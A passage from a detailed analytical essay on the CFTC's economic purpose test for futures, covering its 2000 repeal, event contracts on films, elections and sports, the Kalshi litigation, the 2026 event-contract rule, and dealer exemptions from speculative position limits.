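The certificate need not name anyone who would hedge with the contract. An exchange that expects only speculators to trade the contract can truthfully certify it if it is hard to manipulate and breaks no other rule. Before 2000 the exchange had to persuade the CFTC, but now the CFTC has to find a violation, and it usually has one business day to do so before trading starts. If the CFTC suspects a false certification, it can suspend the listing while it brings proceedings.

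Sources differ on what happened to Guideline No. 1, the CFTC's instructions for applicants. The CFTC says it withdrew the guideline after the repeal. Omarova writes that a revised version still called for exchanges seeking voluntary approval to show a hedging or pricing function. On either account, an exchange that certified the contract itself did not have to show such a function.

### The separate exclusion of swaps

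The same Act settled the legal status of swaps, and people often treat the two changes as one. A swap is a private agreement to exchange payments. For example, a company with a $10 million loan at a floating interest rate might agree to pay a bank a fixed 6% on that sum and receive the floating rate in return. If the floating rate rises to 8%, the bank pays the company the $800,000 a year it owes its lender, and the company's cost stays at the $600,000 it pays the bank.

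Swaps developed in the 1980s among banks and large companies, outside the futures exchanges, so no exchange had to show the CFTC an economic purpose for them. Jickling (2003) explains in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, a report for Congress, that the legal problem was instead that a court might decide a swap was an illegal future and refuse to enforce it, because the law required futures to trade on a regulated exchange. The CFTC exempted swaps from regulation in 1993 on four conditions, such as individually negotiated terms, but Jickling found that by 2000 the market met only one of them, the limit on who could take part.

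The Act removed this doubt by excluding financial swaps between large or wealthy parties from CFTC regulation. Congress could have excluded these swaps and kept the purpose test for exchanges, or ended the test and regulated swaps. The two decisions were connected mainly through competition, because the exchanges complained that they needed approval for products very similar to those that banks sold without it.

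### Weighing the explanations

Exchanges had complained about delay since at least 1982. This explains the fast track well but the repeal less well, because by 1999 many contracts could clear review in 10 or 45 days. Even a short wait can still matter when a competitor has none. Daniel Rappaport, chairman of the New York Mercantile Exchange, told Congress in 1999 that CFTC review had "marginal, if any value" and added cost, uncertainty and delay.

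The difficulty of predicting how people will use a contract is not a convincing reason for the repeal in 2000. Prediction was just as difficult in 1974, and the CFTC had only ever required a reasonable expectation. Since 1992, the CFTC had not even required a separate showing of hedging or price basing.

That change helps explain why the test disappeared so quietly. In its June 1999 revision of the guideline, the CFTC described proof that a contract would resist manipulation as "central" to an application. Once exchanges no longer had to make a separate case for a contract's purpose, the agency lost almost nothing by ending that requirement. But the Act also ended mandatory pre-trading checks for vulnerability to manipulation, which the redundancy of the purpose test did not justify.

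Competition better explains why approval as a whole ended. Foreign exchanges were entering the US market, and the market in private derivatives had grown much faster than the exchanges. Jickling gives examples of exchanges capturing another country's business: Singapore dominated futures on Japanese share indexes, and London had been the centre for futures on German government bonds.

Jickling also gives reasons to doubt how much regulation was hurting US exchanges. The main costs of trading on an exchange, such as traders' deposits and the daily payment of losses, came from the exchanges' own rules. Strong regulation might also attract customers who wanted a market they could trust. The Act let exchanges set up less regulated markets for large traders, but a year later none had proposed one. The exchanges faced competition, but there is little evidence that they lost much business because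 of contract approval.

Omarova puts more weight on lobbying. Brooksley Born, who favoured stronger regulation of derivatives, left as head of the CFTC on 1 June 1999, and the exchanges filed their petition 24 days later. William Rainer, Born's successor, announced his resignation five days after Congress passed the Act. Omarova concedes that it is hard to draw definite conclusions, but suggests that Rainer's mission had been to deregulate.

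The dates alone are weak evidence, because the CFTC had already relaxed its requirements in 1992 and 1997. Born's best-known dispute was also about swaps. A 1998 CFTC paper on private derivatives so alarmed the Treasury and other regulators that Congress temporarily barred the agency from acting on it.

What happened to the July 1999 pilot is better evidence of the industry's influence. The CFTC received seven comments: five from futures exchanges, one from a futures industry association and one from an association of commodity merchandisers, who deal in the commodities themselves. The exchanges unanimously opposed approval after listing, and within four months the agency had dropped it. The agency may have found the exchanges' arguments persuasive, but six of the seven comments came from the futures industry, which stood to gain from the change.

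The groups with the most to lose from speculation had also become less important to the market. Farmers and grain merchants were the main commercial users of futures when Congress first regulated them. By 1999, financial and currency futures made up about two-thirds of the contracts traded on US exchanges, according to Jickling. Some farm groups raised concerns about the bill, so the House Committee on Agriculture generally kept farm products on the most strictly regulated type of exchange. This gave some protection against manipulation but did not restore the purpose test.

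### Why drug approval survived

Omarova compares the economic purpose test with the US system for approving new medicines. Drug companies also complained about slow approval, but nobody seriously threatened to abolish that system. The companies won faster approval for some drugs only after mobilising patient groups who wanted access to new treatments, and the government still required approval. The European Union introduced a new approval system for chemicals even though chemical companies warned that it would cost them billions of euros.

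Omarova attributes the difference mainly to each system's goals. Few politicians will argue against protecting life and health. The futures test was meant to discourage excessive speculation, and people disagree about when speculation is excessive or whether it does any harm. The exchanges could cite a public benefit of their own, the competitiveness of US markets, and the CFTC had no obviously stronger argument. Omarova acknowledges that the agencies also differed in culture and capacity, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of their goals.

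Weak evidence for the test probably also contributed to its removal. A drug regulator can defend a refusal with clinical trial results, but the CFTC had no comparable way to show that a contract would be useless, and it had never formally prohibited one for lacking an economic purpose. When the exchanges said that review added little, the agency could point to badly designed contracts it had corrected, but not to a harmful contract that the purpose test had kept off the market.

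### Would the test have prevented the 2008 crisis?

In July 2010, as Congress was finishing its response to the financial crisis, Senator Dianne Feinstein said that since 2000, traders had bet billions of dollars on derivatives "that served no commercial purpose at all". In its 2026 proposal, the CFTC interprets this as a reference to the contracts Feinstein blamed for the crisis. Its preliminary view is that the economic purpose test would probably not have stopped them, because such a wide range of contracts had passed it.

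Credit default swaps, one of the products widely blamed for the crisis, illustrate the CFTC's point. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if a particular borrower defaults. A bank that has lent to the borrower can buy the swap as a hedge, while a fund that has lent nothing can buy an identical one to bet on the default. If the test required only that businesses could be expected to hedge with the product, the bank's need would be enough to pass it, and the fund could then trade the swap too.

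The test also applied only to contracts listed on exchanges, and credit default swaps were private agreements. Keeping it in 2000 would not have affected them unless Congress had also extended it to private derivatives.

In *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis* (2011), the legal scholar Lynn Stout also blamed the 2000 Act for the crisis, but on the grounds that it had removed an old common-law limit on private speculation. Courts had traditionally refused to enforce a bet on prices made outside an exchange unless at least one party was hedging. This was also a purpose test, but courts applied it to individual trades after they were made. Under this rule, the bank's swap would have been enforceable, but a swap between two funds with no loans at stake would not.

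So Stout and the CFTC could both be right. A test that approves whole products would probably have let credit default swaps through, while a rule about each trade might have discouraged much of the betting, though the size of that effect is uncertain. Jickling reports that private derivatives had already reached $81.4 trillion by June 1999, before the Act removed the legal doubts. That figure totals the sums on which payments are calculated, which far exceed the money at risk. It suggests that the doubts had not deterred dealers much, but it combines hedges with bets, and the CFTC's exemption had already partly reassured dealers.

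Even a perfect check for hedging could have missed some of the danger. Suppose that ten banks each own $1 billion of mortgage bonds, and each buys full protection against losses on them from the same seller, which has $2 billion of capital. If the bonds lose half their value, the seller owes $5 billion and fails, and the banks lose most of their protection. A regulator who examined each purchase separately would have found that all ten were legitimate hedges, and would have had to add up the seller's promises to see the problem.

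## Hedging claims for film, election and sports contracts

Exchanges no longer had to show an economic purpose after 2000, but the argument about purpose returned whenever one of them listed something that looked like a bet. Most of these products were event contracts, derivatives whose payout depends on whether a stated event happens. A typical one pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who buys it for 60 cents gains 40 cents or loses 60. According to the Congressional Research Service, people commonly read such a price as a 60% chance of the event.

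The CFTC doubted early on that anyone would use these contracts mainly for hedging. In a 2008 request for comments, quoted in its 2026 proposal, the agency called them "information aggregation vehicles" and asked what public interest they would serve if people traded them mainly for information and not to manage commercial risk. It received 31 comments and took no further action.

### Film receipts

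In March 2010, an exchange called Media Derivatives asked the CFTC to approve futures and options on the opening-weekend revenue of the film *Takers*. The law no longer required a hedging purpose, but the CFTC looked for one because film studios and others had raised concerns. It found that the contracts "can perform hedging and price discovery purposes", since profits in the film industry depend directly on box-office revenue. It approved them in June 2010, and two weeks later it approved another exchange's contract on *The Expendables*.

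A film distributor that expects a $20 million opening could hedge by selling futures at that figure, then collect $5 million if the film took only $15 million. But a distributor may also control the marketing budget, release date and number of screens, so the business with the best reason to hedge is also well placed to manipulate the result. The exchange's rules required large traders with such control to report their decisions. Studios that traded had to set up internal barriers, and their staff who compiled the revenue figures could not trade.

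The CFTC had shown only that hedging was possible, meaning that some business bears a risk the contract could offset. Showing that hedging is probable is harder because it takes evidence that businesses will trade the contract to hedge, such as statements from the businesses themselves or figures showing that the contract would track their losses. Only trading records can show actual use. The old test's "reasonable expectation" standard required probable use.

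A month after the first approval, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its response to the financial crisis, which removed box-office receipts from the legal definition of a commodity. The only other exclusion is onions. The contracts never traded, so nobody learned whether film companies would have used them.

The CFTC now interprets the ban as a sign that Congress agreed with it that box-office receipts had been a commodity and that the economic purpose test was not required. The first inference is reasonable, because Congress would hardly need to exclude something that the definition did not cover. The second does not follow, because Congress can ban a product without taking a view on how the regulator assessed it.

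### The 2010 rule on event contracts

The Dodd-Frank Act also allowed the CFTC to prohibit an event contract, but only if the contract involves illegal activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or a similar activity that the CFTC adds by regulation, and the CFTC determines that the contract is contrary to the public interest. Exchanges can still list contracts on their own certification, and a contract remains legal unless the CFTC makes that determination. The statute does not define "gaming" or "public interest".

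The rule's legislative history contains only one discussion of it, a short exchange on the Senate floor in July 2010. CFTC commissioner Dan Berkovitz quoted part of the exchange in a statement on a later case (Berkovitz, 2021, *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Related to Review of ErisX Certification*). Senator Dianne Feinstein asked whether the CFTC could treat a contract as gaming if its "predominant use" was speculative. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the rule, replied, "That is our intent." She added that contracts on events such as the Super Bowl "would not serve any real commercial purpose" and that people would use them solely for gambling.

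The CFTC later took this conversation as evidence that Congress wanted to restore the old economic purpose test. But Feinstein was describing a stricter test of predominant use, which would reject any contract that speculators dominated. The old test did not limit speculators' share of the trading. Feinstein's test would also depend on actual use, which a regulator cannot observe before trading begins.

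By 2026 the CFTC had changed its position. It argued that Lincoln "never expressly adopts Senator Feinstein's reasoning", which is hard to reconcile with the reply that Berkovitz quotes. It argued more persuasively that remarks by two senators are not law and that Congress knew about the old test but did not write it into the statute.

The CFTC's 2011 regulation added to the confusion. Its text barred exchanges from listing contracts involving any of the named activities and did not mention a public-interest finding. But the regulation also set up 90-day reviews of individual contracts, which would be unnecessary if all such contracts were already illegal. The agency did not define "gaming".

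### The Nadex election contracts

The CFTC first used the new power against the North American Derivatives Exchange (Nadex), which had certified contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress and who would win the 2012 presidential election. In April 2012 the CFTC prohibited the contracts, reasoning that betting on an election is a form of gambling and that the contracts could harm the integrity of elections. It also found that the economic consequences of an election were too unpredictable to reasonably expect anyone to hedge with the contracts, and that nobody could use their prices to set other prices.

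An election contract can fail as a hedge against a policy because the election result may not determine whether the policy is adopted. Suppose an importer expects a new tariff to cost it $2 million if a certain party wins the Senate. It buys contracts that pay $2 million if that party wins. If the party wins and does not impose the tariff, the importer has an unearned gain. If the party loses and the tariff passes anyway, the importer pays the tariff and also loses the price of the contracts.

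But an imperfect hedge can still be worth buying. If the tariff is far more likely under one party than the other, the contracts reduce the importer's risk on average. In 1999 the CFTC had approved futures on Atlanta temperatures, which also only roughly match a gas supplier's losses. Whether the match is close enough depends on the business and the contract's price, so the CFTC needed evidence about particular businesses to support such a general conclusion.

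### The ErisX football contracts

In December 2020, an exchange called ErisX certified contracts on National Football League games. The contracts copied three common bets: which team wins, whether a team wins by more than a stated margin, and whether the two teams' combined score exceeds a stated number.

ErisX said that licensed sportsbooks, the businesses that take bets from the public, would use the contracts to hedge. This claim had only recently become plausible. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down the federal law that had confined most legal sports betting to Nevada, and by 2021 half the states had legalised it.

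A sportsbook has a risk to hedge when its customers favour one side. Suppose they bet $3 million on the home team and $1 million on the visitors, all at even odds. If the home team wins, the sportsbook pays out $3 million in winnings and keeps $1 million in losing bets, so it loses $2 million. If the visitors win, it gains $2 million. To hedge, it could buy 4 million contracts that cost 50 cents each and pay $1 if the home team wins. The contracts would gain $2 million if the home team won and lose $2 million if the visitors won, so the sportsbook would break even either way.

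ErisX also said that stadium owners and vendors could hedge, because winning teams draw bigger crowds and are more likely to host extra games in the play-offs. But these businesses' income depends much less directly on the result of any one game. Suppose a home play-off game would earn a food vendor $100,000, and each defeat during the season lowers the chance of hosting one by five percentage points. Each defeat costs the vendor about $5,000 on average, and the vendor would have to bet against the home team week after week to cover the risk. A contract on whether the team hosts a play-off game would fit the vendor's risk much better than a contract on a single game's score.

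ErisX proposed to exclude the public and admit only commercial firms with a risk to hedge and designated market makers, which are professional traders that agree to quote prices. All of them would also have to meet a legal standard that generally only institutions and wealthy investors can meet. ErisX was therefore proposing to test traders' purpose as well as making a claim about the product.

The CFTC opened a 90-day review on 23 December 2020 and received 25 comment letters. On 22 March 2021, a day before the review was due to end, ErisX withdrew the contracts. Another commissioner, Brian Quintenz, wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Brian D. Quintenz on ErisX RSBIX NFL Contracts* (2021) that staff had drafted an order prohibiting the contracts and that ErisX withdrew them hours before the commissioners finished voting, probably because it expected to lose.

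No prohibition appears on the record, although the prospect of one apparently stopped the contracts, as may also have happened under the old test.

#### The dispute over the evidence

According to Quintenz, the draft order concluded that the record "does not establish" a hedging use for the contracts. It also found that no commercial transaction would be priced using them, and that they could promote sports gambling. The order allowed that new data might change the agency's view.

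Berkovitz agreed that the evidence was too weak but did not object to sports contracts in principle. Bookmaking was now lawful in many states, so hedging its risks was a legitimate purpose. An exchange still had to meet the old economic purpose test, and Berkovitz thought ErisX had not. The American Gaming Association, which represents licensed sportsbooks, told the CFTC that some of its members expected the contracts to have "limited utility for their individual operations". Berkovitz wrote that ErisX had provided no evidence for its claims about vendors and other businesses outside gambling.

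Quintenz would have voted against the order, mainly for legal reasons. Under the 2010 rule, a contract is allowed unless the CFTC determines that it is contrary to the public interest. Quintenz therefore argued that the CFTC had to show the contracts had no hedging use, but the draft order required ErisX to show a hedging use. At least 13 of the 25 comment letters said the contracts could serve as a hedge, and many explained how, but the order discussed none of these letters. The CFTC had also not told ErisX what standard of proof it would apply, if it had one.

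Quintenz also considered the statute unconstitutional because Congress had given the agency no guidance on what "public interest" meant. He took no position in the statement on whether the football contracts should have been allowed. He described the economic purpose test as potentially "a useful tool" but said Congress had not enacted it.

Quintenz has the stronger argument about the burden of proof, since the statute makes permission the default. But the 13 letters are weak evidence that businesses would probably use the contracts to hedge. Two of the four he cites came from the trading firms Susquehanna and GTS, which could have earned money by quoting prices and had no bookmaking risk of their own. The sportsbooks were the businesses that were supposed to hedge, and their trade association was lukewarm. Quintenz himself said it was "at least logically possible" that the sportsbooks would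 qualify.

ErisX could have gathered better evidence by asking sportsbooks for records of past imbalances, calculating how much the contracts would have reduced their losses, and obtaining statements about how much they intended to trade. It would also have needed to compare the contracts with the sportsbooks' existing methods, since a bookmaker can adjust its odds to attract bets on the less popular side. Quintenz was right that if the agency wanted this kind of evidence, it should have said so. Without such evidence, the case depended almost entirely on who had to prove what.

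#### The exclusion of the public

Berkovitz also objected to the limits on who could trade. US exchanges must give impartial access, so they may screen traders for financial and operational soundness but not for wealth. As far as he knew, no exchange of this type had ever shut the public out of a contract.

The limits would also have protected sportsbooks from competition. Sportsbooks could have balanced their risks with one another on the exchange, while the public still had to accept the sportsbooks' odds, which include a margin for the bookmaker. The public might get better prices if it could trade on the exchange. Berkovitz added that ErisX's plan to exclude anyone seeking to profit from the result of a game would, if applied consistently, exclude the sportsbooks too.

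Berkovitz concluded that an exchange that admits hedgers must also admit speculators. The argument about competition is persuasive, but the result is awkward for a purpose test. A fairly small group of sportsbooks could establish the purpose of a football contract, and the exchange would then have to offer the contract to everybody, because limiting trading to people with the approved purpose would break the access rules.

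### What the Kalshi court decided

In June 2023 the exchange Kalshi certified contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress. The CFTC prohibited them that September, finding that they involved gaming and activity that is illegal under state law. It then applied what it called a form of the old economic purpose test and found that the economic effects of controlling a chamber were not direct enough to make the contracts useful for hedging. The contracts also paid all or nothing and settled only every two years, which made them worse hedges. Finally, the agency worried that traders might spread false information to influence an election or the contract's price.

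Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb of the federal district court in Washington vacated the order. The parties disagreed about what it means for a contract to "involve" gaming. The CFTC argued that buying an election contract amounts to placing a bet, so the contract involves gaming. Kalshi argued that only the underlying event matters. The court agreed with Kalshi and found that the underlying event, control of Congress, was neither a game nor illegal.

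That decided the case, because the CFTC may consider the public interest only if a contract involves one of the named activities. The court did not decide whether the contracts were contrary to the public interest. The judgment therefore does not settle whether businesses can hedge with election contracts, or whether the CFTC may apply an economic purpose test where the 2010 rule does apply. The CFTC appealed but dropped the appeal in May 2025, after a change of leadership.

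The ruling also limits when purpose can matter. The CFTC cannot use the 2010 rule to prohibit an event contract that falls outside the named activities, even if everyone who trades it is speculating.

In January 2025 the CFTC began reviewing two sports contracts and asked the exchange to suspend trading, according to the Congressional Research Service. The exchange refused, and the agency took no action to stop the contracts.

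### The 2026 rule

In June 2026 the CFTC proposed replacing its 2011 regulation. It approved a final rule on 4 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, says the final rule replaces blanket bans with a two-step public-interest test. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect 60 days after publication.

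Under the June proposal, the CFTC would judge a contract's purpose by weighing several factors, none of them decisive. It would favour contracts that were useful for hedging or pricing, provided useful information, or supported responsible innovation and fair competition. A particular risk of manipulation or insider trading, or difficulty in policing the market, would count against a contract. A "reasonable potential" for hedging or pricing would be a significant point in a contract's favour, but exchanges would not have to show it. The old test required them to show that commercial use was probable.

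The CFTC rejects the economic purpose test as its standard and calls its own reasoning in the Nadex case incorrect. But Cleary Gottlieb lawyers North, Morris and Stathaki (2026) write in *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don't Predict (and Those Who Do)* that the CFTC's proposal "revives an economic purpose test" as part of the public-interest factors. Both descriptions are defensible, because exchanges have a reason to argue that businesses will hedge with a contract but can also win without making that argument.

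The proposal counts games and sports as gaming, but not elections or awards, and classifies a contract only by the event that settles it. A contract on how many touchdowns a player scores therefore involves gaming, unlike one on attendance at the same match. Review would apply to a contract on which baseball pitcher records the most strikeouts, but not to one on who wins the Cy Young Award, which baseball writers give to the best pitchers.

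North and colleagues advise exchanges that they can either design contracts to fall outside the named activities or build a record showing that a contract serves the public interest. The first option can be easy. In the pitching example, an exchange can avoid the review by settling the contract on the writers' vote instead of the strikeout count, although many of the same people would probably trade it for the same reasons.

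The proposal generally favours contracts on the results of sporting events. It disfavours those on injuries, referees' decisions, single plays, fights, and games below college level. Purpose does not explain this list well, because a team that owes an injured star a large salary has a clearer and better reason to hedge than most people who trade on the final score. The disfavoured contracts are risky because one person may be able to cause the event or know about it early. The CFTC can identify a risk of manipulation more easily than a lack of purpose, as was also true before 2000.

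The CFTC would also consider whether banning a contract would send traders to foreign markets with less supervision. This is a reasonable concern, but it favours popular bets regardless of their purpose.

The CFTC would have 10 days after listing to begin a review and another 90 to issue a written order. If it missed either deadline, the contract could stay on the market, and the exchange would not have to suspend trading in the meantime. Exchanges listed about 1,600 new event contracts in 2025, or roughly six every working day, compared with an average of five a year between 2006 and 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. The proposal would let the agency review similar contracts together, but it could still investigate the purpose of only a small proportion.

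### Senator Lincoln and the Super Bowl

In April 2026, former senator Blanche Lincoln wrote to the CFTC from the Lincoln Policy Group about the agency's plans for event contracts. She said the Super Bowl had "strong commercial value" because of its effects on advertising, clothing sales and hospitality. In 2010, she had used the Super Bowl as an example of an event with no real commercial purpose.

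The legalisation of sports betting explains only part of the change. It gave bookmakers in many more states a lawful risk to hedge, which is why Berkovitz was willing to consider football contracts. But advertisers, clothing companies and hotels already depended on the Super Bowl in 2010.

The two statements are easier to understand as answers to different questions. Suppose a clothing company prints $1 million worth of shirts declaring one team the champion. If that team loses, nobody will buy them, so the company hedges with contracts that pay if the other team wins. The contracts have a possible commercial purpose, as Lincoln said in 2026. If ten companies said they planned such hedges every year, the purpose would be probable.

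Suppose traders stake $500 million on the game and the ten companies account for $10 million of it. Trading records would show 2% hedging and 98% speculation. The contract might well pass the old economic purpose test, because ten companies hedging every year is more than occasional use, but it would fail the predominant use test that Lincoln endorsed in 2010.

The CFTC gives little weight to what Lincoln said on the Senate floor, but it cites the 2026 letter in support of its approach. The letter may be sensible advice about sports contracts, but it is weaker evidence of what Congress meant in 2010 than the floor statement, because no other legislator had read it when they voted.

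### Who trades these contracts

Trading on CFTC-registered prediction markets, which specialise in event contracts, exceeded $25 billion in 2025. Sports reportedly account for more than 85% of trading on Kalshi. Critics of the CFTC's policy say many of these contracts are purely speculative, and the volume of public sports trading makes that plausible. But neither figure separates hedging from speculation, because a sportsbook covering a $2 million imbalance adds as much to the total as a group of fans betting $2 million.

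Better data may be coming. The CFTC approved new reporting requirements for some event contracts on 23 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Data Reporting for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026) reports that the rule makes exchanges collect data on traders' identities and that reporting starts on 29 January 2027.

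Knowing who is trading would help the CFTC estimate how much hedging takes place, though it would not establish the purpose of each trade. If the agency can tell which accounts belong to sportsbooks, hotels and clothing companies, it can calculate how much of the trading they do. That would give a rough upper limit on hedging by those businesses, since some of their trades may be bets. To learn more, the agency would need to compare the trades with the risks they might offset, for example by checking whether a sportsbook bought contracts on the team its customers had backed.

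Under the June proposal, such evidence would usually arrive too late for the contract that produced it, because the CFTC must begin a review within 10 days of listing. It could still be useful for later contracts. For example, records from one football season could show whether anyone is likely to hedge in the next.

### Prices that inform people who do not trade

The strongest reply to these doubts about hedging is that an event contract can be useful even if nobody hedges with it. People with good information have a reason to trade, their trades move the price, and anyone can then use the price as a forecast without buying a contract. The CFTC cites research in which prediction markets were more accurate than opinion polls. The agency also argues that the price reflects how strongly traders hold their beliefs, because they risk money on them.

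The agency compares event contracts with corn futures. A farm equipment manufacturer can use corn prices to plan how many harvesters to build, and an investor can use them to decide whether to buy shares in the manufacturer, though neither trades corn. Similarly, a hotel near a stadium could use contracts on a team's results to set room prices, and a restaurant could use them to plan staffing. A property company with land nearby might use the contract prices to decide how to hedge with other financial products.

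Quintenz's more persuasive example is a contract that an exchange could have listed in March 2020 on whether restaurants in California and New York would be allowed to serve customers indoors within a year. Quintenz had hedging in mind, but a restaurant owner could also have used the price, without trading, to decide whether to renew a lease. The market might have produced a forecast that restaurants could not easily get elsewhere.

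Forecasts of football results are different because sportsbooks already publish odds on the same games. An exchange may improve on those odds, but a hotel benefits only from the improvement. If the odds give the home team a 60% chance of winning and the exchange price implies 62%, few hotels would change their room prices.

The information argument excludes some contracts. Nobody can have useful knowledge about the next spin of a roulette wheel, so the public would learn nothing from a contract on it, and the CFTC would probably prohibit it. The agency has similar doubts about contracts on where a military attack will take place, because the people who know are generally not allowed to trade. For most other events, somebody can use a forecast. The proposal makes the standard even easier to meet by letting the CFTC consider related contracts together, so a contract that provides little information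 by itself can qualify as part of a larger set.

Claims that contract prices provide useful information also need evidence. The hotels and restaurants the CFTC mentioned are only possible users of the prices, just as the vendors ErisX mentioned were only possible hedgers. An exchange could support the claim by naming businesses that buy its price data and showing what decisions they made with it. It could also compare its forecasts with published odds and polls to show whether the prices added anything new.

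## How users gamed purpose tests in commodity trading and life insurance

US futures regulators also apply a purpose test to traders. They limit how much of a contract a speculator may hold but exempt hedgers. Life insurance has a similar but much older test, which requires the buyer of a policy to have an interest in the insured person's survival. In both cases, investors who could not pass the test found someone else who could.

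### How a bet became a dealer's hedge

In 1936 Congress authorised limits on speculative positions to prevent excessive speculation from causing sudden or unreasonable price changes. In 2008 the limit for Chicago wheat was 6,500 contracts, or 32.5 million bushels. A merchant with 100 million bushels of grain in its silos could exceed the limit to hedge all of it by selling futures. According to the CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives* (2021), the merchant had to justify the excess with a monthly report of its dealings in the physical commodity. The agency could use these reports to compare the merchant's futures position with its physical grain.

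In 1991 the CFTC's staff began to accept a different kind of hedger. The CFTC's *Concept Release on Whether To Eliminate the Bona Fide Hedge Exemption* (2009) describes the first case without naming the firm. A large pension fund wanted to invest in a commodity index, which tracks the prices of a basket of futures. This one included wheat, corn and soybeans. An affiliate of a big commodity merchant agreed to a swap that required it to pay the fund if the index rose. To protect itself, the affiliate planned to buy the futures in the index. It needed more than the limits allowed, so it asked for a hedger's exemption, which the staff granted.

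Suppose a pension fund wants to bet on 100 million bushels of wheat. It can buy no more than 6,500 futures contracts itself, but it can sign a swap with a dealer, who will owe it $100 million if wheat rises by $1 a bushel. The dealer buys 20,000 futures contracts, which would gain the same amount, and so breaks even whatever the price does. The market receives the same order for 20,000 contracts that the fund would have placed without the limit.

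The pension fund would not have qualified for the exemption, as the CFTC acknowledged in a footnote, because it had no commercial business in grain and so no price risk to offset. The dealer truthfully reported a risk in its application, but that risk existed only because it had sold the fund a bet. If offsetting that kind of risk qualifies as hedging, any speculator can avoid the test by placing a bet through a dealer, who then qualifies for the exemption.

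The legal basis for this was the CFTC's definition of a hedge as a position that "normally" stood in for a later transaction in the physical commodity. In 1987 the agency reasoned that "normally" did not mean "always", so a futures position could be a hedge even if nobody was producing, selling or using any grain.

The staff attached three conditions to the exemptions. The futures had to offset a specific price risk, could not be worth more than that risk, and could not be held into the month of delivery, when markets are easiest to manipulate. These conditions were sensible, and the first two made it hard for a dealer to add bets of its own, but none of them concerned the client's reasons for wanting the swap.

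In 2006 two index funds asked for relief from the limits although they had no swaps to hedge, only a promise to their investors to track an index. The staff decided that this was not hedging but told the funds it would not act against them for exceeding the limits, because they were pursuing "a legitimate and potentially useful investment strategy". An applicant could now exceed the limits for a purpose other than hedging, the purpose of the exemption.

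The exemptions also made official statistics less informative. From 1924, the government's reports on futures markets sorted positions into hedging and speculation. In 1982, the CFTC began sorting them by whether the trader was commercial or non-commercial, and it counted dealers with exemptions as commercial. A pension fund's bet placed through a dealer therefore looked like business by the grain trade. By 2006, dealers and other non-traditional hedgers held a significant share of the purchased contracts in several major markets, and in January 2007 the agency began publishing index traders' positions separately.

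### The 2009 wheat report

*Excessive Speculation in the Wheat Market*, a June 2009 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that index traders' holdings of Chicago wheat contracts grew from about 30,000 in early 2004 to about 220,000, or 1.1 billion bushels, in mid-2008. CFTC exemptions let some index traders hold far more than the 6,500 contracts allowed to other speculators, in one case up to 53,000.

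The subcommittee concluded that index funds had pushed Chicago wheat futures too high and opened a wide gap between futures and cash prices (Irwin, 2009, *Index Funds and Commodity Prices... Here We Go Again*). The CFTC's chairman welcomed the report as "timely and significant" (Gensler, 2009, *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler*).

The gap matters to hedgers because a hedge works only if the futures price and the local price come together as delivery approaches. The Kansas farmer sold futures at $3.50 a bushel, and they made up for the fall in wheat to $3.00 only because the futures price fell to $3.00 too. If the futures price had risen to $4.00 while local wheat sold for $3.00, the farmer would have lost 50 cents a bushel on the futures and ended up with $2.50, less than the $3.00 a farmer who had not hedged would have received.

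Goldman Sachs, which had created one of the main commodity indexes, defended index investment before the subcommittee in July. In *Testimony of Steven H. Strongin*, Strongin (2009) argued that more producers want to sell futures than consumers want to buy them, and that index investors fill the gap. These investors are mostly pension funds and endowments, which can carry the risk of falling prices more cheaply than a farm business can. They don't use up any wheat, because they sell each contract as it nears its end and buy a later one instead of taking delivery.

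Index investors held 22% of all positions in Chicago wheat, according to Strongin's figures, while other speculators held 52% and commercial traders held 26%. These percentages count both buyers and sellers, so they understate index investors' share of the buying side, because index investors almost always buy. If all their positions were purchases, they would account for 44% of that side.

Strongin first compared Chicago wheat prices with those of crops outside the indexes. Minneapolis wheat prices swung even more than Chicago's, and rice and oats followed similar patterns. Strongin also cited statistical evidence that changes in ordinary speculators' positions accounted for 27% of the variation in Chicago wheat price changes, while changes in index positions accounted for about 2%.

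The comparison is fairly good evidence that index buying was not the main cause of the big price swings. It isn't conclusive, because traders who find Chicago wheat expensive can buy Minneapolis wheat instead and push up its price too. The statistical result is weaker evidence, because money that flows in slowly and steadily could hold a price up for years without the flows and the price moving together from one observation to the next.

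Strongin blamed the gap between futures and cash prices on the design of the Chicago contract, which made delivery difficult for producers and gave buyers valuable options. If he was right, the remedy would be more delivery sites and easier terms, some of which the exchange had already introduced. His explanation is plausible, since the CFTC had fought the same exchange over delivery terms for corn and soybeans in the 1990s. Strongin had helped to build and manage index products, which is a reason to check his argument but doesn't refute it.

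However the dispute over prices is resolved, the exemption let speculators avoid a limit meant for them by going through a dealer. If their trading was harmless, the CFTC could have openly raised the limit for everyone. Instead, it kept a strict limit for speculators who bought futures directly while allowing a looser one for those who could arrange a swap.

### What the CFTC changed in 2020

The CFTC's staff had already suggested a remedy in September 2008, after demanding data from 32 dealers and index traders. In their report, they described dealers' futures trades as "essentially an amalgam of hedging and speculation by their clients". They proposed making a dealer's exemption depend on who its clients were and how much they held.

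The CFTC asked for comments on this in 2009, and its questions show how hard it would be. It asked how anyone would verify that a client was a commercial hedger, whether the dealer's own certification would be enough, and who would check the undisclosed clients of a client that was itself a dealer.

Congress removed the word "normally" from the statute in 2010. The CFTC took this to mean that a hedge in a physical commodity must always be connected with producing, selling or using it, so exemptions for dealers covering investors' bets had to end. The agency adopted new rules in 2011, but a federal court threw most of them out in 2012, and three more proposals were never adopted before the agency approved a final rule in October 2020. Since January 2023, positions built up under the exemptions have had to fit within the limits, as FIA's *Beyond the Limit* (2026) confirms.

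A dealer can still exceed the limits on behalf of a client who is hedging. Suppose a dealer holds 20,000 wheat contracts, 5,000 to cover a swap with a flour company that is fixing its costs and 15,000 to cover a swap with a pension fund. The first 5,000 are exempt, and the other 15,000 count towards the limit. Dealers can no longer use the 1991 route, because the exemption now depends on the client's purpose.

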